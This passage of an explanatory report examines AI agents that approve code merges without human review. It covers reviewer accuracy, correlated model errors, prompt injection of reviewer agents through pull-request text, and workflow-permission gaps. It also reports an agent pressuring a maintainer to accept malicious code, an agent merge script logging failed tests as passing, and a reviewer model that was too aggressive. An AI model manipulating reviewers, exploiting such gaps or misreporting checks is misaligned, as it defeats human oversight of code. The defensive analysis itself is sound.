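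PyTorch presents the system as a way to speed up changes that are already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging. Under the playbook, authors are also expected to read every line of AI-generated code they submit to the main repository, which does not accept unreviewed AI code. Automatic approval would therefore replace the second reader, but the maintainer who submits the change would still have read it. Meta's automated changes, by contrast, can land without anyone reading them.

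PyTorch also planned an AI checker that would look for specific problems, such as an unintended new public feature. The project distinguishes this from code review and says it does not replace human reviewers. Another proposal would give the owner of an area of code some time to respond before anyone could merge a change to it. If the owner didn't respond, the change could go ahead after an ordinary review.

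PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) describes an agent that starts work only after a maintainer has approved a pull request. It runs the project's tests, fixes simple failures and gets the change ready for a person to merge. The maintainer's approval covers the exact code at that moment and the visible text on the page. If anything from an untrusted source arrives later, the system stops. The agent can therefore save maintainers work without making the approval decision.

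According to an October 2026 post in PyTorch's developer log, Claude had been too aggressive as a reviewer. The post offers it guidance on when to request changes, and suggests separately fixing problems that were already in the code. It also discusses suspected problems that the reviewer can't confirm from the nearby code, and real problems with low stakes. An approval system needs a rule for each of these cases, because blocking all of them would send many sound changes back to people.

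### Limits and evidence compared

The table summarises the four systems as their makers, or reports about them, described them at the dates shown.

| System | Who may submit | What is excluded | What triggers a person | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's RADAR (2026 paper) | Eligible employees with an on-call rotation, and vetted automated sources | Open-source code, code under financial-reporting law, code needing extra reviews, blocked files and runbooks | Failing any check, or the author's choice | Revert and incident ratios for over 535,000 changes, but no comparison on similar changes |
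| Claude Approvals (November 2026) | Authors in connected GitHub repositories, subject to the team's policy | Whatever the policy reserves for people | A policy rule that requires sign-off, or a branch rule that only a person can meet | One Anthropic team's merge and revert trends, without counts or outside checks |
| Copilot approvals (September 2026) | No limit by author in the announcement | Everything by default, then any repository or path that administrators haven't enabled | No valid approval from Copilot | Tests of Copilot's findings, but none of its approvals |
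| PyTorch's version of RADAR (planned in May 2026) | Maintainers who can already approve changes to the same files | Changes from all other contributors | A change that does not meet the low-risk criteria | A favourable remark about RADAR's use inside Meta, without figures |

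## What goes wrong when nobody reads the verdict?

If an agent's approval is the last requirement for merging and nobody reads it, a change the agent wrongly approves goes straight into the main code. The table shows six ways this can happen by accident, using the insurer's customer portal as the example.

| Failure | How it starts | Why the change passes | What merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed defect | A developer gets a date calculation wrong for leap years | The agent reads the line but overlooks the error | Some customers see the wrong payment date |
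| Fault outside the diff | A shared function starts returning pence instead of pounds | The edited lines are consistent, and the agent doesn't open an older report that uses the function | The report overstates payments a hundredfold |
| Wrong requirement | A ticket says to hide claims "closed for a year", but the insurer still makes payments on some of them | The code does what the ticket says | Customers can't see claims that are still paying out |
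| Mismatched description | The description mentions a permission check that the coding agent never committed | The reviewer agent takes the description as evidence | Customers can open each other's claims |
| Broken review | The review times out | The gate fails open | Any fault the change contains |
| Harmful combination | Two pull requests each add 30 requests a second to a system that accepts 50 | Each is safe by itself | The system overloads |

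### Defects that the agent reads past

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewer agents on 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories, using bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half it was found afterwards. Claude Opus 5 did best of the ten models. Its top five findings included 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found after the merge.

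When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Six leading models opened that file in 95.6% of runs and reported something about it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In roughly a quarter of runs, the agent commented on the right file without identifying the bug. A person who read such a comment might look at the file and find the bug, but if the agent reported only a minor finding, a merge rule would let the change through.

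Agents have more trouble finding bugs that aren't visible in the diff. The odds that they detected a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible there. On another 800 tasks, from two large private repositories, the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones, and this difference explains about a fifth of the fall. A company with a large private codebase can therefore expect agents to miss more bugs than public benchmarks suggest.

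Agents also did worse on bug-fix pull requests, where the odds of detection were about half as high as for new features. Yang and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrates on whether the fix works and overlooks what else it breaks. A team might easily class a small fix as routine and let an agent approve it.

### Correct code for the wrong requirement

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a separate specification can only check the code against itself. If a coding agent misunderstands a request, it may write code and tests that agree with each other, so the reviewer has no contradiction to find. A written requirement helps only if it is correct. Someone who handles claims at the insurer would probably object to the ticket in the table, because they know that some closed claims still pay out. The agent could take this into account only if somebody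 had written it down where the agent looks.

A convincing explanation from the reviewer doesn't prove that its verdict is correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more often, or defend a wrong decision with persuasive reasons that don't reflect how it made that decision.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

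*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 agent-written pull requests and flagged 406 (1.7%) as having descriptions that matched the code poorly. Its scoring formula checks, for example, whether a description that mentions tests comes with changes to test files. In a hand-checked sample, the formula missed almost half of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms, so the 1.7% is only a rough estimate.

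The researchers also classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes that the code didn't contain, and in 22% it left out significant changes. Either error can mislead a reviewer who starts from the description.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the others. Some of the flagged pull requests were visibly unfinished, with placeholder text as the description, so the gap doesn't prove that people caught false claims.

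AI reviewers can wrongly assume that code is correct. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, taken from the website-testing tool Selenium, the description and a code comment both stated the intended behaviour. The code failed to implement it, but all the models endorsed the faulty line. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 assumed the defective line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. The defects in both tasks were honest mistakes; the next section covers deliberate attempts to influence the reviewer.

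### Warnings that the merge rule ignores

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), published by Bashi AI, a small financial-technology start-up in London, describes twelve weeks of work at the company. Manji leads a team of three engineers there, and coding agents contributed to most changes. On 1 October 2026, a merge script that the agents used read a summary status instead of the result of the required test. It merged four pull requests and logged them all as passing. The test had failed on three of them and hadn't started on the fourth before the merge.

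GitHub's branch rules would normally have stopped these merges, but the team was suspending enforcement during emergency security work, which left the script as the only check. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main code that day, so the error may have done no harm.

On 16 October, one of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. The precondition had no effect on the merge rule because the reviewer had written it only in prose.

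### Small changes that add up

Benchmarks usually present one pull request at a time, so they don't measure how often agents approve changes that are harmful only in combination. Teams have good reason to keep pull requests small, because AI reviewers miss much more in large ones. But splitting a large change can hide a fault that a single diff would have shown.

Bashi AI had a related problem with a redesign that agents had built as eight pull requests, each based on the one before. An engineer approved each one. An agent then merged seven of them, one into the next, in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the code in the pull request below it, so six of the approvals were for earlier versions of the code than the ones that merged, and the tests on the new versions hadn't started.

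The branch rules didn't cover these intermediate merges, but they protected the main code. GitHub cancelled the approval of the combined change, which had grown to 1,325 lines in 56 files, and required a new approval and test run. Manji points out that nobody can tell from the records whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as its parts. If an agent had given that final approval, it would have reviewed a change of the size at which AI reviewers perform worst.

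### Second readers with the same blind spots

In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, the agent approved 33 defective ones. A second reader who catches half of all defects would reduce that to about 17 if the reader's misses were unrelated to the agent's. If the reader caught only defects that the agent also catches, all 33 would remain.

Similar models may miss the same problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, mainly with multiple-choice questions, that models tend to make the same errors. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. So although more accurate models may need less checking, they may also be less useful for checking each other.

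*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the effect in reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. In a new session without the original conversation, the same model found 56 of the errors and missed 94. A second new Claude session found 8 of the missed errors, while a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 29. At those rates, a second review would miss about 30 of the 33 defective approvals if the same model did it, and about 23 if a different model did.

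GPT-5.4 did better partly because it is a stronger reviewer: it found 64 errors by itself. But Claude's lower detection rate doesn't fully explain why its second review added so little. Song's other two Claude runs found 29 and 37 errors, so an independent review at that level would have found about 18 to 23 of the 94 missed errors. GPT-5.4 also found fewer of those 94 than the roughly 40 expected from a fully independent review, probably because some errors are hard for any reviewer to find.

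These figures are tentative. Song worked alone, only a third of the material was code, and nobody manually checked the automatic matching of findings to errors. Both totals were also the highest of the runs Song compared. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the results don't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a better one.

Self-review looks more promising in an experiment with code alone. For *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had models write solutions to 116 programming problems, then had a model review and correct them without running the code. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, got 33 wrong. It repaired 21 of these when it reviewed its own work, while Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 26. Claude got only ten wrong, and each model repaired three of those. A model can evidently find many of its own mistakes, and a different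 model doesn't always find more. But these problems were self-contained, and the reviewer had the full requirements.

Favouritism seems to be a smaller problem than shared errors. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that one Claude model preferred its own code to DeepSeek's, but much of this was a preference for documented code. When only one of two solutions had explanatory notes, Claude chose it 84% of the time. Once such surface differences were removed, no individual model showed a significant preference for its own code. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested text rather than code, and found that models rejected valid corrections to their own drafts about as often as fresh sessions of the same models did.

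### Fixing the code until the review passes

Tools such as Claude Ship can repeat the cycle of review and repair until the reviewer has no findings left that block the change.

Suppose a change contains ten defects and the reviewer can recognise six of them. A successful loop fixes those six and leaves the other four. The code is better than before, but its review is now as clean as one for flawless code. The number of findings helped to distinguish good changes from bad ones before the loop, but afterwards every change that merges has a clean review, so a pass is little help in estimating how many defects remain.

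Repairs can also introduce new faults. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Codex repaired three of Claude's solutions but broke 13 that had worked, which reduced the share of correct programs from 91.4% to 82.8%. When Claude reviewed its own work, it repaired three and broke three. A loop that runs tests would catch some of these new faults, but not those that both the tests and the reviewer miss.

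More rounds of review don't necessarily make the reviewer more accurate. In Song's data, a repeated review within the same session had an F1 score of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a single review in a new session. Of the nine comparisons in the main test, only this one showed a statistically significant difference.

Loops can still be worthwhile. Claude's corrections raised the share of correct Codex programs from 71.6% to 89.7% in a single pass. The researchers could measure this gain because they had tests that neither model could see. A team that knows only that the reviewer stopped objecting can't tell whether its code improved in this way or whether, as in Imbue's test described earlier, the agent acted on legitimate comments but the code scored no better.

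### How good is the human review being replaced?

Supporters of unattended approval can reply that the human review it replaces is often cursory. ITPro reports that half of developers say they don't bother to check AI-generated code because doing so takes longer than reviewing a colleague's. Reviewers may also become less critical with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written pull requests in public projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

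The agents' code may have improved over that period, which would make more approvals and fewer comments reasonable. But the same projects became less likely to approve human-written changes, so reviewers weren't growing more lenient about everything. Agarwal and colleagues regard this as the opposite of their finding that more agent-written changes now receive a human review. Both could be true, since reviews can become more common and less thorough at the same time.

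Many agent-written pull requests never had a second reader. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes a study by Raida and Hou of 25,264 such pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of cases, only one developer handled each pull request, typically by reading the agent's code, correcting it and merging it. The merge rate was 81.2% with one reviewer and 80.3% with several people.

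The similar merge rates don't show that extra reviewers are useless. The study didn't track reverts or later bugs, and the type of work differed. New features were most common among lone developers, and fixes were most common among groups. Human-written code is often merged without anyone else's approval too. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 61% of the human-written pull requests that no third party had approved were still merged.

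Of every 100 bugs in the benchmark from Yang and colleagues, human reviewers had caught 50, Claude Opus 5 caught about 72, and the two together caught about 82. The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs found before and after merging, so the human figure doesn't measure human skill. But the agent found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that had got past whatever review the projects carried out, which supports the case for replacing a weak human review with a good agent.

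Removing the human reviewers would still mean missing about ten of the 100 bugs. These reviewers worked on popular, well-maintained projects, where review is probably better than average. If hurried reviewers caught only a random half of the bugs these reviewers caught, removing them would mean missing about five. The human reviewers were better than the agents at finding code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs.

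Adding a person who reads only the agent's verdict would prevent fewer failures than adding one who reads the code, because the verdict would reveal a timeout or an unmet condition but not a defect that the agent had missed. Manji warns that a person who only validates an agent's findings may share its blind spots. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews directed expert developers towards minor issues without helping them find more of the serious ones.

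### What a person adds besides finding bugs

A person can use knowledge that isn't in the repository to question whether the team should make the change at all. The two engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. One of them found a test that passed in the automated checks but failed in three of five runs on their own computer. But re-approving an unchanged diff after a branch update took "close to zero effort", and a team would lose little by automating that.

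A team member who reads a change carefully also learns about the code, while one who skims the diff learns little. If separate agents write, review and repair a change, the team may not try to understand the code until there is an outage. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that people involved in agent-written pull requests are often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code. They may understand their request better than the resulting code.

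An approval also makes somebody responsible. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they judge AI-written pull requests. When deciding whether to approve one, they gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations, and they valued a clear statement of who owned the change. These are opinions, not observed behaviour, but they suggest that a clean review from an agent wouldn't satisfy many of them. A company can assign responsibility without a review, as Meta does when it requires authors to have an on-call rotation. That determines who deals with a failure, but it doesn't mean anyone else has checked the change.

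### Incidents after an agent's approval

As of November 2026, there appears to be no detailed public account of a serious fault that merged on an agent's approval alone. Such faults probably exist. Meta's paper on its RADAR system reports a low but nonzero incident rate for changes the system reviewed, but doesn't describe any of the incidents.

The nearest well-documented case is a bug in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. On 26 March 2026, the company released a change meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug cleared it on every later turn instead, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive (company report, quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

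Anthropic reports that the change had passed several human and automated reviews and multiple kinds of tests. Because people had reviewed it, this isn't a case of unattended approval. The company later reran Code Review on the faulty pull requests. With access to the other relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but the testers already knew these pull requests contained a bug, and they didn't report how many false alarms the same setup would raise on sound changes.

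Two outages at Amazon's cloud business involved missing review rather than a wrong approval. Landymore, in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, summarises a Financial Times report that engineers let AI tools make changes without a second person's approval. One outage, in December 2025, lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed access permissions an employee had set wrongly and called AI's involvement a coincidence. It then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, according to PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'*. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that, after further incidents, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

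An incident caused by an agent's approval would be hard to recognise from the outside, because GitHub records which account approved a change, and an agent may be using a person's account. Between 3 and 16 October, Bashi AI merged 263 changes into its main code, not counting those from an automated dependency tool. For 71 of them, the only approvals were ones an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub lists all of these approvals as Manji's, and even he can't tell which reflected his own decision. He doesn't report whether any of these changes caused a fault.

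Tracing a fault back to the change that introduced it is also difficult. Yang and colleagues linked bug fixes to earlier pull requests using a standard method that finds the last edit to the faulty lines. A language model then checked the 1,168 links and rejected 432, often because the last edit may only have reorganised code that was already faulty. Most teams fix the bug and move on, and few companies publish an account of what went wrong. The approval products are also new, so faults that take months to surface would not have appeared yet.

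## Can the author of a change influence the agent that reviews it?

Yes, because a reviewer agent reads text that the change's author wrote, including the code, its comments and the pull request's description. The model receives this text together with its own instructions, and it doesn't reliably separate the material it should judge from the instructions it should follow. Security researchers call text that steers a model this way prompt injection. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that a researcher used prompt injection on AI agents in three vendors' own repositories.

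The faults described in the previous section got past the agent by accident. If an author is trying to get a bad change approved, benchmark results are a poor guide to the risk, because they mostly come from ordinary pull requests. A second agent may not help much, since it reads the same text as the first.

Even an author with no malicious intent can expose the reviewer agent to a stranger's text. For example, a coding agent at the insurer could copy part of a customer's bug report into a pull request. GitHub (2026) announced on 27 August that Copilot could automatically review pull requests from bots, including GitHub's own coding agent, if the organisation allows reviews without a Copilot licence. Copilot's approval feature followed five days later. A team that turns on both features should check whether Copilot can approve changes from GitHub's coding agent.

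### Warnings and enforced limits

One simple defence is to tell the model in its prompt to treat the diff as untrusted and not to follow any instructions in it, as the freeCodeCamp tutorial does with Claude. This probably helps, but the warning is only more text for the model to interpret. Soldani classes instructions as advisory, unlike permission rules and sandboxes, which limit what an agent can do regardless of the model's output.

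The tutorial's script also sets firmer limits. It rejects unreadable answers, gives Claude no tools, and removes text that looks like a password or key before sending the diff. The format check doesn't verify the verdict itself, so an influenced model could still return a correctly formatted "pass". That does limited damage in the tutorial because the verdict is only a comment.

Anthropic says that its protections for Claude Code significantly reduce the risk but that no system is completely immune. A team should therefore assume that somebody will occasionally influence the agent, and limit what the agent could then do. According to Help Net Security, when nobody checks each step, the software around the model becomes the security boundary because it turns the model's output into commands, file reads and network requests. The researcher found that two decisions by this software could each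 be reasonable alone but unsafe together, so a team needs to consider a job's permissions in combination.

### Cline's two jobs

The workflow in Cline's documentation uses one job to run the agent and another to post its review. The workflow starts with no permissions, and each job gets only the ones it needs. The first job can read the code, the pull request and the results of other checks, but can't change them. The second can write to pull requests, but it doesn't run the agent or download the code.

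The second job's code sets the review type to "comment", and Cline warns teams that customise the workflow not to read the type from the agent's file. If they did, the agent's output could determine whether the job approved the pull request, and separating the jobs would no longer protect the merge.

Cline also explains that the agent in the first job can still run any shell command, read the team's code and the key for its AI provider, and reach the internet. Cline recommends using a key with a spending limit and keeping all other secrets out of that job.

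Other projects and products restrict the agent further:

- Pigweed, an open-source project for embedded devices, gives Claude no shell commands in one of its workflows, because the job holds a secret and a token (an access credential) that can write.
- With a plain-text prompt, the Claude Code action gives Claude no shell access until the team grants it, according to Anthropic.
- GitHub (2026) announced in June that administrators could keep chosen file paths out of Copilot's reach during a review.
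- GitHub (2026) put Copilot's reviews behind a firewall by default on 17 July, but the firewall doesn't work on runners that a company hosts itself.

Some of these restrictions make the review worse. An agent that can't open a file may miss a fault that depends on it, and one that can't run commands can't use them to check whether a possible fault is real. Even with every restriction in place, text in the pull request could still influence the review.

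### Why the power to approve raises the stakes

If the author of a change influences an agent that can approve it, the change can be merged without a colleague's decision, which would still be needed if the agent only commented. The team can't solve this by removing the agent's permission to approve, because the agent needs it for its job.

Other permissions also become more dangerous. An agent that can push code and approve pull requests might add a harmful edit and then give the approval that lets it merge. An agent that can dismiss reviews might remove a colleague's objection. The newsletter Main Branch reports that anyone with write access could once dismiss a blocking review, but GitHub now lets a team choose which people, teams or apps may do so. A team can use this setting to exclude its agents.

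The official Claude app for GitHub has a single set of permissions, including write access to code, issues and pull requests, for all of Anthropic's GitHub features. Anthropic says GitHub doesn't let a team accept only some of these permissions. A team that uses only the Claude Code action can create its own app with fewer permissions, but Code Review requires the official app.

The safest limits on approval don't rely on the model's judgement. If GitHub enforces Copilot's file-path setting outside the model, an author who influences the review could get a bad edit to the insurer's help pages approved, but not one to its login code. Claude Approvals uses a model to interpret the policy, so text in a pull request might affect both the findings and the decision about whether the policy allows approval.

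### Pull requests from forks

Strangers can use forks to propose changes to a public project, so GitHub restricts the jobs that pull requests from forks can start. Under the usual trigger, `pull_request`, GitHub withholds the repository's secrets from these jobs. The agent then has no key for its AI provider, so Cline's workflow skips pull requests from forks.

Switching to the `pull_request_target` trigger would make the review run, but it also gives the job access to secrets and a token with write permission. Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* describes it as a trap for users who expected a safer version of `pull_request`. Cline tells teams not to use it for automatic reviews. SonarSource, a code-analysis company, recommends particular care with organisations and repositories created before 2023, when GitHub made read-only access the default for workflow tokens.

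*The Official Codex GitHub Action* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends two workflows for OpenAI's reviewer. The first runs on a pull request from a fork, without access to secrets. When it finishes, the `workflow_run` trigger starts the second, which has access to them. But SonarSource lists `workflow_run` among the triggers that are risky when a job downloads code from a fork and uses it in later steps. Vaughan's example has a step named "Checkout failing ref", so a team that copies it should check what that step downloads.

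Many projects let only trusted people start a review. Anthropic's Code Review has such a rule for forks, as described earlier, and later commits need a new request, according to its documentation. OpenWrt, an open-source project for network routers, has a workflow called *Claude Code Review* that responds only to the project's owners, members and collaborators. By default, the Claude Code action checks that whoever triggered it is a person with write access, but a team can make exceptions.

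These rules check who asked for the review, not who wrote the text. If a maintainer requests a review of a stranger's pull request, the request passes every check and the agent reads the stranger's text. Cline therefore tells maintainers to read a fork's pull request before starting the workflow by hand. This is sensible, but it means a person has to read the change, so approval is no longer unattended. PyTorch's plan avoids the problem by limiting automatic approval to changes from trusted maintainers.

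Short-lived credentials can reduce the damage from a leak. Anthropic's action can exchange a token from the GitHub run for access to Claude, so the team doesn't have to store a permanent key. An agent influenced by a change's author could still misuse its access while the job is running.

### Who controls the review's own files?

The author of a pull request can include edits to the files that control its review, such as the workflow and the agent's instructions. The safest option is to read these files from the default branch or the base branch (the branch the change would merge into), so that edits to them in the same pull request can't affect the review.

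The table shows which version each system uses, according to documentation from Cline, GitHub and Apache, and a vulnerability entry from the security company Rapid7.

| File | Version used in the review | Date or release |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow started by `pull_request` | The pull request's version | Undated documentation |
| Workflow started by `pull_request_target` | Default branch | Since December 2025; previously the base branch |
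| Copilot's instructions and skills (reusable task guides) | The pull request's version | Since 17 July 2026; previously the base branch |
| The Claude Code action's `.claude/` folder and `.mcp.json`, which configure its tools | Base branch | Since version 1.0.74 |
| Hooks and plugins in Cline's workflow | Base branch | Undated documentation |

The first row describes a serious limit of Cline's design. Anyone who can push a branch to the repository can edit the workflow and give the agent's job more permissions. Cline says its restrictions protect against text in a pull request, so they don't protect against a colleague or coding agent with permission to push. Requiring a code owner's approval keeps the edited workflow out of the main code, but it may already have run.

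`pull_request_target` prevents this by using the default branch's workflow, but it also gives that workflow the secrets and write access described above. The change in December 2025 closed a gap in this protection. Before then, according to Apache, an attacker could target a branch that had an older, vulnerable version of the workflow.

In July, GitHub changed how Copilot reads its instructions so that teams could test new ones before merging them. This is convenient when Copilot only comments, but since September a pull request may also have been able to change the instructions Copilot follows when deciding whether to approve it. These instructions can be in several kinds of file, including `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md`. A team that allows Copilot to approve pull requests should require a human code owner for all of these files and keep them outside the paths that Copilot may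 approve.

Before relying on Claude Approvals, a team should also test which version of the policy file applies when a pull request edits that file.

### A person before the workflow runs

GitHub can also make a workflow wait for a person before it runs. When Copilot's coding agent opens a pull request or pushes changes, GitHub treats it like an outside contributor, and no workflow starts until someone presses a button. On 13 March 2026, GitHub announced that repository administrators could turn this step off (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*). The step remains on by default because workflows may have access to secrets, but it delays the test results that the agent needs to correct its work.

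The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, advises against using self-hosted runners with public repositories. For projects that do so anyway, it recommends requiring approval for all external contributors and reading the proposed changes before each run.

Approving a run is a smaller task than reviewing the change, because the person only has to decide whether the code is safe to run. They should look closely at edits to workflows, build scripts and tests, which may run immediately. The step adds little protection if they approve out of habit. Administrators who want merging without a person involved will probably turn it off, which is least risky where workflows have no access to secrets and their tokens are read-only.

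An author can also put pressure on a human reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a maintainer who refused to approve malicious code despite pressure from an AI agent under test, and warns that safety in several such cases depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the outsider who had warned the maintainer began to doubt his conclusion during the argument. He confirmed it by running the code in an isolated environment, a check that a hurried reviewer might have skipped.

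## What checks and records are needed if no person reads the change?

If no person reads a change before it merges, the team needs another way to find out how often the agent approves changes it shouldn't. The team also has to limit the harm from bad approvals that it discovers late or never. Both are easier if the team starts before the agent can approve changes.

### A trial in which verdicts have no effect

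Claude Approvals has an observe-only mode for this purpose, which reports the decisions the agent would make without approving anything (Spargo, *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*). ITPro quotes Anthropic's advice that most customers should use this mode "to build confidence" before changing their branch rules to require the agent's approval. Anthropic also suggests starting with a single repository, according to The Tech Portal. A team that uses Copilot can get a similar record from the approval assessments that GitHub includes in its reviews, as described earlier.

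During the trial, people review and merge as before, and the team records the agent's verdict and the person's decision on the same commit. The reviewer should decide before seeing the verdict, because someone who has just read a confident approval may look less carefully. The table shows invented results for 1,000 pull requests.

| | Person approves | Person sends it back |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would approve | 680 | 20 |
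| Agent would not approve | 220 | 80 |

The team should read all 20 pull requests that the agent would have approved but a person sent back. If 12 contain a real fault and the reviewer only wanted a different style in the other eight, the agent would have made at least 12 bad approvals out of 700, or 1.7%.

The 680 that both approved may also contain faults, since people and agents can miss the same ones. If a second developer reads a random 100 of these and finds one fault, the best guess is about seven in all 680, which raises the estimate to 2.7%. That guess is very uncertain because it rests on a single fault, and the 680 could plausibly contain as many as 37.

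The agent would leave people to review the 220 changes that only the person approved. The person may have overlooked faults in some of them, so the team should read a sample before treating them all as false alarms.

A trial can't show how developers will behave once the agent's verdict counts. They may split changes to fit a class that the agent can approve, or check their own work less because they expect the agent to catch mistakes. So the team has to keep checking after the trial ends.

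### Authority for one class of change at a time

After the trial, the team can let the agent approve only the kinds of change it judged well. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, suggests starting with documentation and sample data for tests, keeping people in charge of login and payment code, and measuring the results before letting the agent approve more kinds of change.

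Anthropic's Claude Code team has a more detailed scheme, according to @IT. A classifier rates each change as low, medium or high risk. Low-risk changes include documentation, wording, internal features and additions behind a feature flag (a setting that turns new behaviour on or off). They need no human approval if they pass the automated reviews and security checks. One person must approve ordinary product changes and changes to sensitive parts such as the automatic updater. Two people must approve changes to the riskiest code. A second classifier can flag a change for human review even when its risk rating doesn't require it.

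A team that copies this scheme should also decide whose approval counts. According to Spargo, a Claude Approvals policy can specify whether the author counts as a human approver. If the author counts, they can satisfy a rule that requires one human approval without a second person reading the change.

### How many approvals should the team audit?

Once the agent has authority to approve changes, the most direct way to estimate how often it approves bad ones is to have an experienced developer closely read a random sample of the changes it approved. The developer shouldn't see the agent's findings first. The team can also check suspicious-looking approvals, but it should count those separately because they aren't a random sample.

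Suppose the developer audits 300 approvals and finds no bad ones. If 1% of all approvals were bad, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make it even less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad approvals. After *n* audits with no bad approvals, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Upper bound on bad approvals | Clean audits needed | Reading time at 20 minutes each |
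|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 100 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 199 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 998 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,985 hours |

A team whose agent approves 50 changes a week would need 60 weeks to reach the third row and more than 11 years to reach the last, even if it audited every approval. Auditing every approval would also mean that people were again reading every change the agent approved.

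The bound also rises if the audits find bad approvals, to about 1.6% for one in 300 and 2.1% for two. If the 300 audits are split equally among three classes of change, a clean result gives a bound of about 3% for each class, because each has only 100 audits. A team that wants to give the agent authority over a new class can't rely on clean audits of an easier one.

### Planted defects

When bad approvals are rare, auditors spend nearly all their time on sound changes. A team can learn faster by testing the agent on changes known to be defective. It could put bugs it has already fixed back into otherwise sound changes, and run the agent on them in a separate copy of the repository where nothing can reach customers. The copy should leave out any history that contains the fix, because the agent might find it there.

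If the agent approves 12 of 60 such changes, it misses about 20% of them, with a plausible range of 12% to 32%. The rate of bad approvals again depends on what people submit. If 2% of changes are defective and the agent approves all the sound ones, a 20% miss rate means about 0.4% of its approvals are bad. To establish a bound that low, a team would need to audit roughly 750 approvals and find no defects.

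The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted bugs resemble the ones developers now submit. Using old bugs partly addresses the earlier objection that bugs inserted by a language model may be unusually easy to spot, because old bugs are real. But a team can reuse only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

Planted defects can test the auditors too. If auditors find only half of the defects planted in the audit sample, they probably miss many real faults as well. Assuming they miss half of the real faults, 300 clean audits give an upper bound of about 2% instead of 1%.

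### Tracing a fault back to its review

The team will discover some bad approvals only when something breaks. It should then find the pull request that introduced the fault and look up what the agent reported about it. According to @IT, the Claude Code team asks in its incident reviews which layer of checks should have caught the problem.

This is possible only if the team saved the evidence when the change merged. A useful record would include:

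- the exact commit that the agent approved, and the account it used
- its findings, its verdict and the level of review
- the versions of the model, its instructions and the approval policy
- the results of the required checks, and any branch rule that was off at the time
- the person who requested the change.

SLSA's *Source*, part of a security framework for the software supply chain, sets requirements for some of these records. From Level 2 of four, the platform that hosts the code must produce tamper-resistant evidence of who made each change, when they made it, and which controls the platform enforced. If code enters the main branch while a control is switched off, the team can claim that control only from a later point. Bashi AI's suspension of its branch rules would have caused such a break in continuity. SLSA leaves the detailed format to the platform, so a team should check that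 the evidence includes the agent's model and instructions.

Tracing faults back to approved changes gives a minimum count of bad approvals, because some faults never surface and others are hard to attribute to a specific change. Adams and colleagues note that attribution at Meta can be imperfect when several changes land close together.

### Why revert rates undercount and arrive late

Revert rates are easy to collect, and the Claude Code team watches them along with incident rates. @IT explains that if both rates rise, the team has only moved human time from reviewing to repairing, not saved it. These rates are therefore a useful warning sign, but a poor estimate of how many approvals were bad.

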